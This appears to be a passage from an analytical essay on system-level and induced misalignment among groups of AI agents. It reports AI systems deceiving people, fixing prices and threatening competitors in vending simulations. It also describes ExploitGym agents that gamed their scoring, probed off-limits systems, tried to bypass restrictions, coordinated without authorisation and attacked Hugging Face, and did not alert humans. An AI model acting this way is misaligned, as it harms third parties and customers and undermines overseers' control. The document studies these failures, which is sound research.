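Copies of one model can also interfere with each other even when their goals don't conflict. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the same name for a new branch, or separate line of work. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in different runs called their first one "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

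Similar agents don't necessarily make more mistakes, but they make them at the same time. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a certain mistake. On average, 1.5 agents make it, whether or not they are alike. If they choose independently, all 30 will practically never make it at once. If they always choose alike, all 30 make it 5% of the time, and otherwise none do. A service that can handle five mistakes at a time would almost never fail with independent agents, but would fail one time in 20 with agents that always choose alike.

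When agents choose the same branch name, the clash is a failure of the system, because no single agent's choice was wrong. The operator could prevent it by assigning names, and the developer might prevent it by making the model's choices more varied. But when agents share a bad judgement, each one that acts on it is at fault, and their similarity turns an agent-level error into a failure of the whole group.

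In Anthropic's experiment, copies of Claude played repeated rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards, even though players who always choose alike are better off if they all cooperate. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude, but still expects them to be more alike than people in the same situation.

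### Training models to win over an audience

In these experiments, the models stayed the same while their surroundings varied. Competition can also change the models if developers train them on the outputs that win. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. They wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them.

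El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. The table shows the results of the second method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, and the last two columns give the share of messages that an AI checker judged to contain misrepresentation or disinformation.

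| Model and task | Win rate | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both training methods, some form of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. Simulated audiences preferred the trained models, and human participants also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

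Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. In the sales task, Qwen's increase amounts to about four more misleading pitches across 1,024 test products, and its win rate barely improved. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by only 5.7%.

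It is also debatable how much of this is due to competition. The two versions came from the same model, so the training in effect rewarded an audience's approval. A company with no rivals that wanted persuasive advertisements could train its model the same way and might get the same result. Competition does give companies a reason to continue the training, because one that stops may lose customers to others that don't. El and Zou point out that the public bears most of the harm from the deception, as with other externalities.

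The result is induced misalignment that outlasts the conditions that caused it. Once trained, the model deceives more often even when it has no rival, so testing it alone can detect the change. Retraining one company's model would fix that model's behaviour but leave every company under the same pressure.

### Lying and cartels in the vending business

In another case, a developer noticed such an effect and removed the training it believed had caused it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs simulations in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year. In one version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. A page titled *Andon Labs*, in an online digest of one of Anthropic's reports, quotes instructions that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

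According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 offers an explanation for Opus 4.7's behaviour. Anthropic found that training the model in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left this training out of Opus 4.8.

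Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour then disappeared is only partly right. Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, but it still fixed prices, less often than its predecessors. In one run it agreed to a competitor's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened other agents with a price war if they did not keep to the agreed prices. Anthropic's account mentions dishonesty but not cartels, and concerns the version of the simulation without direct competition. So there is better evidence that the training caused the lying than that it caused the cartels. Even for the lying, comparing two releases gives weaker evidence than training one model with and without the business tasks, because successive releases differ in many ways.

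Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. At the highest reasoning setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted prices about twice as high from suppliers. Anthropic attributes this to weaker defences against scams and weaker negotiation, both of which the missing training would have addressed. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning also made the model lose track of earlier events. At a lower reasoning setting, the gap was smaller, with Opus 4.8 finishing with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971. Anthropic is trying to develop training that improves business skills without the dishonesty.

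When Opus 4.8 did turn down a chance to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty in the simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, more often gave ethical reasons. This is a discouraging sign about the newer model's character, but it suggests that sanctions could restrain such a model if it expects someone to enforce them.

Collusion became more common again in the next model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, but later in the same run suggested it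 as "market stabilization". Like Opus 4.8, it often identified the setting as a simulation in which no real customer would pay more.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). The same model therefore ended 98% of its conflicts over the rewritten program in a truce and formed cartels in most of these simulations. Both results could come from a readiness to make deals with other agents. Making deals served everyone's interests better than sabotage in the shared codebase but worked against customers in the market. Training the model to be less willing to make deals might reduce both cartels and truces.

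A model can also collude and then betray its partners. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but still proposed price floors and ways to divide up products. It then broke 11 truces, while a GPT model broke two and a Kimi model broke one. Opus 5 should not have made price agreements, but breaking them may well have left customers better off.

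## Deployed systems and investigated incidents

The vending simulations charged no real customers, and researchers could rerun each one with a different model. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have only a record of what happened once, though that record sometimes contains a useful comparison, as it does for German petrol stations.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Software that automatically sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how it affected stations' margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price. An earlier version (Assad and colleagues, 2021) found that margins rose only at stations with a local competitor. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but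 rose 28% if both did.

Where two stations compete, margins rose only when both adopted the software, so the rise is an interaction effect. If the software were simply better than a manager at finding the most that drivers will pay, it should also have raised margins at stations with no competitor, but it did not.

The study's weakness is that the researchers did not know which stations used the software. They inferred it from abrupt changes in each station's pricing behaviour. About 30% of stations changed in several respects within four weeks, most of them in mid-2017, when the software was spreading. If the method mislabels stations at random, the true effect is probably larger than the measured one. But two managers who stopped competing without using the software might also change their pricing at the same time, and the method could then record both stations as adopters.

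Stations also choose whether to adopt, and their choice may depend on local market conditions. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from its chain headquarters' decision to adopt, which depends less on any one station's local market.

The study cannot show why margins rose. The programs may have learned that undercutting a competitor brings retaliation, in which case each program served its owner and drivers paid higher prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article based on the study, also discuss collusion through software that competitors have all adopted. In that case, more of the blame would fall on the software's supplier.

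### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the start of the collapse to a single sale. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader hedging a shareholding used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

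Under such a rule, the program's own sales can lead it to sell more. Suppose 10,000 contracts are traded in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass those contracts back and forth and volume doubles to 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyers want to hold them. A person watching the price would probably have slowed down.

The program needed the right conditions to do so much damage. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concludes that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. The sale, worth over $4 billion, then shocked the futures market, and traders who exploit price differences between markets spread the disruption within minutes. According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, a summary of the official report,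 important participants withdrew and some securities traded at absurd prices. Withdrawing is a sensible precaution for a firm that no longer trusts the prices, but when many firms do it at once, the remaining sellers have nobody to sell to.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied individual transactions in these contracts and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. The same pattern had done no comparable harm on the preceding days.

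The selling program was itself faulty because its instructions ignored the price, but whether that fault caused a crash depended on how everyone else was trading. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) names Waddell & Reed as the firm widely reported to be the seller. The firm said that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market. Its statement is believable, but it does not justify using the same program again.

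### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion based on crustaceans and to be publishing manifestos against humanity. Some commentators thought groups of agents were developing aims that nobody had given them.

Much of this probably came from people, who write their agents' standing instructions and can also tell them to post at any time. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) looked for signs of this in the timing of posts. An agent left to itself wakes at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decides whether to post. Li measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores zero, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which also average four,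 scores about 1.3.

Li takes a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted attention, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

The percentages are rough. If an agent with no human help posts at random on a fraction *p* of the times it wakes, its score will be about √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. The 15.3% figure may therefore be much too low. The site also closed for 44 hours during the study. If that closure counts as a gap between posts, an agent with 19 gaps of four hours and one of 44 scores about 1.5 and looks human-influenced.

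Li used the closure to check the method, because agents had to log in again afterwards. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li interprets as a sign that people returned first. But Li attributes a rise in regular posting over the next few days to autonomous agents resuming before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

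Other evidence of human influence does not depend on timing. Li cites Wiz security researchers, who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and a 404 Media investigation, which found that people could post as any agent. A hostile post on the site is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a bad disposition or that the group is bad, since a person may have told the agent to write it.

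At first, the agents also had little interaction that could have changed them. In Moltbook's first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of widely used templates (Holtz, 2026, *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*).

Over a longer period, groups did become more distinct. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 100 days of data from 42 of the site's forums. A measure of how much the forums' vocabularies differed rose by about a third. Newcomers tended to join forums whose language already resembled theirs, and agents that fitted in stayed active for longer. Agents that stayed a long time hardly changed how they wrote, which suggests that the forums diverged through sorting rather than by agents picking up local habits. Schelling's segregation model also produces distinct groups through sorting,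 but here some members also dropped out.

*MoltNet* (2026) found more signs that agents influence each other, in a study of 148,000 agents over a month. Agents posted more after getting many upvotes, and their later posts drifted away from their declared personalities. Early hostile posts in a thread led to more conflict in the replies. By contrast, *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) cites a study that found strong inertia in agents' behaviour and minimal social learning. These results may be compatible, since an agent can write hostile replies in a hostile thread without changing how it writes elsewhere.

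Li, Han and colleagues also cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational studies generally cannot distinguish influence within a group from the tendency of similar members to gather, a problem that is much more serious when the group has attacked somebody.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit specified software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board it had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its private data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported these findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents'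 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had found the answer in the permitted way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold information about how the scoring worked.

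Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

That agent said it carried on because the task was broken and its peers were doing the same. An investigator also has to consider why the model found these reasons sufficient.

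### The model's dispositions

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. In its technical report, OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When it reviewed one of the training runs, OpenAI found that the model had increasingly probed off-limits systems and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also became more common as training went on.

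Individual agents had misbehaved before a group formed. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to bypass its internet restrictions and failed. This happened before the first messages between agents that OpenAI describes, so other agents probably did not influence it.

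The 95% figure does not show that the research model was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither investigation reports how many agents OpenAI launched on each model. If 95% of all the agents ran on the research model, agents on the two models were equally likely to take part.

OpenAI also found that the disposition depended heavily on the situation. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce the rate by more than 99%. The research model's readiness to break rules may thus have been an "if this, then that" pattern of the kind Mischel and Shoda described in people, which the bare test conditions brought out.

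### The broken tasks

OpenAI used 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Unsolved tasks may still be solvable, but ExploitGym estimates that between 30% and 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

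This is strong evidence that the tasks helped trigger the misconduct. The tasks did not force it, because an agent can report that its task is impossible. Many agents with such tasks never reached the message board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, while 1,200 agents reached the board. Some of the others may have run out of time, since OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part.

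People also made the situation worse. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and linked it to an earlier run of ExploitGym in which agents were communicating without permission. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI later paused its cybersecurity tests to repair the damage but resumed them on 7 July, the day before the agents set up the new board. Better supervision might have prevented the attack without any change to the model.

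### The influence of the group

The clearest effect of working as a group was that the agents could do more. Hundreds of agents could use what one had discovered, and METR judges that together they achieved results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. An agent willing to attack Hugging Face might have failed without this help.

Its effect on what agents were willing to do is harder to establish. On 11 July, after one agent reported a first success against Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Some agents also sacrificed their own chances on the test to help others, which an agent working alone could not have done. They agreed to run experiments that would probably end their own attempts but might produce useful information, and some ran them only after other agents urged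 them to keep their word.

The group also occasionally restrained its members. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Most agents joined the attack for reasons that concerned the test itself. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. In its summary, METR lists a general inclination to help peers among the reasons agents joined, but only a minority of these agents mentioned it. METR did not have time to check the classifications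 carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out things that affected its decision.

### Who found the message board

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. This rate may overstate the effect of peer pressure, because the 533 were far from a random sample of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat.

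Selection could produce such a figure even if the agents didn't influence one another. Suppose 5% of all agents would join an attack whatever the others did, and the remaining 95% never would. If the willing agents are 200 times as likely to find the board, they make up 10/10.95, or about 91%, of the agents on it, so about 91% of the agents there join the attack.

The real agents' behavior was less fixed. Some had been on the board for more than two days, and most joined the attack only after hearing that it could work. But this news gave them an opportunity as well as an example to follow. An agent might have reacted the same way to a note from a stranger, in which case it joined because of the information, not because its peers were joining.

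Agents also appear to have started looking for a group before they belonged to one. About five hours before the main board appeared, other agents in the same tests had set up a different board, which the main board's founder did not know about. OpenAI had deleted an earlier collection of messages on 6 July. Copies of the model kept arriving at the same idea, which suggests that they were disposed to it, and OpenAI believes that training had reinforced this disposition.

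METR could not put single copies of the research model back in the same position, with and without messages from other agents, to compare their behavior. UK AISI did something similar when it replayed Mythos 5's attack, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. Investigators had only about 1,300 transcripts of agents that had found the board, which cannot show how the same agents would have behaved without it.

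The transcripts were also too long for three people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to summarize them. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR warns that its summaries may be too charitable.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a persistent model and messages between agents. There is good evidence for the first two factors and for the claim that messages made the attack more effective. The evidence that messages made agents willing to do things they would otherwise have refused is much weaker.

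### A worse group or worse agents

Anderson describes two overlapping ways to understand the group's role. Contact with the group may have made each agent more misaligned, which would be induced misalignment. Or the group may itself have been an agent, less aligned than its members.

Some agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, which supports the idea that the group made each of them worse. They were already cheating, but attacking a company goes further. Anderson suggests that they may have been easy to influence because the group's example helped them justify what they were already doing.

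The work continued when individual agents could not, which fits the idea of a group agent. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a successor with the same task and more time left. The successor then coordinated several projects that together involved hundreds of agents. Some members kept working for the group when they believed they themselves could no longer pass.

Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and METR does not know why. The interruption is a partial test of whether the group was itself an agent, because Jørgensen and colleagues would count it as one if a goal attributed to it correctly predicted its response. If the group's goal was to break into Hugging Face, it should have replaced its coordinators and carried on, but the attack declined. If its goal was to beat the test, it might well have given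 up on Hugging Face, where it had learned little about the scoring. But hundreds of separate agents that each wanted to pass might have given up for the same reason, so the decline does not show that the group had a goal of its own.

Even if the group was an agent, its goal seems to have been much the same as its members'. Anderson expects groups of misaligned agents to form around more ambitious goals in future, but acknowledges that this one only aimed to do well on a test. The group was worse than its members mainly because it could do more harm.

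If contact with the group made the agents behave worse, developers could train them to resist bad examples, though OpenAI had trained this model to collaborate and would want to keep that ability. If the group was itself an agent, someone also has to monitor it as a whole, because its work can continue after any one member stops. OpenAI plans to train its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken. That should help in either case, since an agent that stops at an impossible task has no reason to seek out other agents.

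## Whether system-level misalignment is more than externalities and coordination failure

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already cheating, so group behaviour doesn't fully explain the attack. Group failures in which every agent behaves well seem to be a better reason to treat system-level misalignment as a separate concept, though a sceptic can reply that economists described such failures long ago and have remedies for them.

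### Two faithful agents

Suppose two agents each serve a different firm faithfully. Each can take an action that earns its own firm 5 and costs the other firm 8. Acting leaves an agent's own firm 5 better off whatever the other agent does, so both act, and each firm ends up with 5 − 8 = −3. If neither had acted, each firm would have ended up with 0.

Neither agent has a bad goal, so this is system-level misalignment if the alignment target is the two firms' joint welfare. It is also a textbook externality, with familiar remedies. A government can tax each action at 8, the harm it does, so that a firm loses 3 by acting. A court can make each firm compensate the other, which has the same effect. Or the firms can agree that neither will act, which leaves each of them 3 better off.

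Computer scientists also have a measure of the loss, the price of anarchy, which is the value of the best possible outcome divided by the value of the worst equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues' two self-driving cars could average 4 but average 3 in equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. In the traveller's dilemma it is 100/2, or 50. For the two firms, the ratio depends on how much they started with. If each started with 10, they have 20 between them at best and 14 in equilibrium, a ratio of 1.43. If each started with 100, the ratio is only 1.03, although they still lose 6 between them.

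The measure works better for quantities with a natural zero, such as travel time. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that in any road network where the delay on every road rises linearly with traffic, drivers who each pick their own fastest route spend at most a third more time in total than they would under the best possible plan. Sourbut and colleagues' bound on principals' losses belongs to the same tradition, which supports the sceptic's view that the mathematics of system-level failure is mostly not new.

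### Cheap bargaining

AI agents might even make private bargaining, one of the old remedies, work better. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute themselves if bargaining were cheap. An agreement would gain the two firms a total of 6, so they would make one if negotiating and enforcing it cost 1, but not if it cost 10.

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects AI agents to cut these costs drastically. In one example, a family's agent knows that their child has asthma and charges diesel lorries for using the street. A lorry's agent then decides whether to pay or take another route, and in an emergency there is no charge. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, and *The Coasean Singularity?* also expect agents to greatly reduce the cost of such dealings.

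Easy communication doesn't stop people from exaggerating. If a developer needs every resident's consent, one resident can hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests that residents privately state the least they would accept and let software turn their answers into a single offer. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price. But suppose three residents would accept 10, 12 and 15, and the developer would pay each of them up to 20. If the highest answer sets the price, the third resident gets more by answering 19 than by answering 15.

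Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this difficulty is general. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the item more, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. Faster agents do not change this. A reader of Krier's Cosmos Institute essay commented that a world of contracts for everything might also favour whoever has the better agent. Krier proposes publicly funded agents for poorer people.

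Krier also leaves it to the state to enforce the agreements, settle whether people start with a right to pollute or a right to clean air, and ban things that should have no price, such as releasing a pathogen. These limits would be familiar to economists, so they do not by themselves call for a new concept.

### Christiano's exchange with Critch

Another sceptical argument is that the agents themselves are to blame. In the discussion under Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the AIs running the companies in the story seemed to be misaligned, since an AI that served its shareholders would not use up what they need to live.

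Critch replied that competition would push boards into telling their AIs to stop checking in with them. Christiano was not persuaded. He thought an AI was misaligned in the standard sense if it kept its board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wanted.

Critch and Christiano were partly using "alignment" differently. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned that tiny shortfalls can compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but said that the AIs in the story knew of something much better for their principals and did not care. Critch later said that the web of companies was misaligned as a whole, although each part served the people around it well enough that they let it continue.

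They also disagreed about how much a company loses by caring about anything besides growth. Christiano imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is only about 31%, which strengthens his point.

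By contrast, someone who saves 25%, roughly today's global rate, would end up about ten times richer but with only a thousandth of their original share. Christiano expects that keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such a rich economy, so they could save nearly as much as their most ruthless competitors. Critch worried that people would find it easiest to keep up by investing in those competitors or copying them.

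Christiano asked for an example in which companies devoted to production cooperate better than the countries they come from. He pointed out that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose business. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but this is an ordinary bargain that both companies' owners would welcome, so it does not explain why the owners would lose control.

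Both men could describe the dispute in economic terms, and Critch called the story a bargaining failure and a tragedy of the commons. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the essay and comments as tkgilbert, explained "agent-agnostic" in similar terms. He would look at the structure of the whole market, including monopolies, regulation and unions, before looking at particular firms, much as an economist who studies industries would.

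### Asking the AI for advice

The same argument came up again four years later with *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seeking power. In the online discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that this would not be an existential problem if each AI truly served its principal.

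Greenblatt argues that people could ask their AIs where a way of running a company or government would lead, and would choose another if it meant losing all control. AI representatives would look after the interests of shareholders and officials, who could vote against changes that threatened their power. Carl Shulman had made the related point to Critch that a handful of governments could force a slowdown if AI threatened to destroy them. Their own AIs would warn them, giving them a strong motive to act, and they would be few enough to strike a bargain.

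However, people do not always want good advice. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, gave the example of Hugo Chávez, who as president of Venezuela could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls. The economists would have advised against the controls, but Chávez either did not ask or did not listen. An AI that respects its principal's wishes may have to respect a wish not to hear something.

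Advice may also come too late to be useful. A defender of the paper imagined two competing teams of people and AIs. One team's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other team's people ask for the same but insist on staying in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the first team wins and its people lose control. Greenblatt asked why both teams could not survive.

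The outcome for the second team depends heavily on whether a weaker team can survive. Suppose staying in charge makes the second team fall behind by 1% a week. After a year, the first team is about 68% more powerful. If only the stronger team survives, the people in the second team lose everything because of a small weekly handicap. If both survive, the second team still has about 37% of the combined power.

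Greenblatt's claim assumes that alignment is solved at little extra cost, and he allows that advice may not be enough for problems that require coordination. He also worries that a few people could use obedient AIs to seize power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar view, estimating that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

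### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI systems, using it to mean how well they satisfy what people want. People keep institutions aligned partly by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on people to function. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

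If AI does the work that people used to do, an institution can stop serving people even though nobody's goals have changed. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 of it from people's work. Closing schools would save 10 but eventually reduce what it collects from people's work by a quarter, or 20. A government that cared only about money would keep the schools open. If AI later provides most of the revenue and people's work provides only 10, closing the schools still saves 10 but loses only 2.5, so the same government would close them.

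Kulveit and colleagues draw their historical evidence from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments tend to be less answerable to the public and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, so strong institutions can survive when a state stops depending on taxpayers. However, even an oil-rich state needs people to run its offices and police its streets, and AI could remove that need as well.

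Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that killed off its followers used to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. If AI systems can produce and spread ideas themselves, this limit no longer holds. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical of the paper overall but calls this a great point.

The argument makes the remedies for the two firms less dependable. A tax on harmful actions works only if a government wants to collect it, and the government may be one of the institutions that are drifting. Krier discusses a version of this problem, which he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu. Rulers cannot make a binding promise not to abuse their power, because nobody above them can enforce it. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage abuse, but a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to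 fear what an audit reveals.

Keeping formal control also doesn't guarantee that people can use it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the hypothetical example of a company board that overrules its AI. The share price collapses because the AI had a much better strategy. The board can still give orders, but its shareholders won't accept the losses that result from overruling the AI.

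### Who would still have money

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would not lose their economic power just because they lost their jobs. Somebody has to own the AI systems and factories, and by default the owners are people. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to these owners. If AIs earned wages, competition among easily copied AIs might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax anything above that.

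This reply shows that Kulveit and colleagues need a further step to get from unemployment to everyone's disempowerment. AIs would have to either own property themselves or make decisions for the owners without representing them properly, and the second brings back agent-level misalignment. But people who own almost nothing could still be disempowered without this step, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that power could become extremely concentrated.

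It also offers a version of the argument in which the owners lose control too. About 20 leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. The AIs do not seek power, but they spend some resources on worthless projects of their own. Customers who tolerate this get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as the belief that an AI is entitled to make paperclips if it wants to. They also come to prefer AIs that play down the danger.

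In this version the agents are slightly misaligned, and competition makes their misalignment much more harmful and discourages anyone from correcting it. Neither "externality" nor "misaligned agent" describes the whole process. This situation may not last long, however. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that developers would have millions of fast AIs working on alignment, and that these AIs would probably either fix the remaining misalignment or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

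### Failures without rivals

In the two-firm example, each action benefits one party at another's expense, but some groups of agents fail even though their members have no competing interests. The teams in Shen and colleagues' study shared a single goal but overlooked ethical constraints, and the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' study followed the majority although none of them had anything at stake. System-level and induced misalignment therefore cover more than externalities between competitors.

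In the 1950s the economist Jacob Marschak began to develop a theory of teams, whose members want the same thing but know different facts and cannot practically share them all. The theory can explain why dividing a task loses information. It is less helpful for explaining why an agent in a consultancy would stop writing to a colleague who had raised an ethical objection, because it assumes that members make the best use of what they hear.

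Economists also described information cascades in 1992. Suppose people choose one after another between two restaurants, and each has a private hint about which is better that is right two-thirds of the time. The first person follows their hint. If the second chooses the same restaurant, the third should join them even if their own hint disagrees, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after that does the same. If people follow their own hints when the evidence is evenly balanced, they end up settling on the worse restaurant one time in five. If a thousand people pooled their hints, they would almost never choose the worse one.

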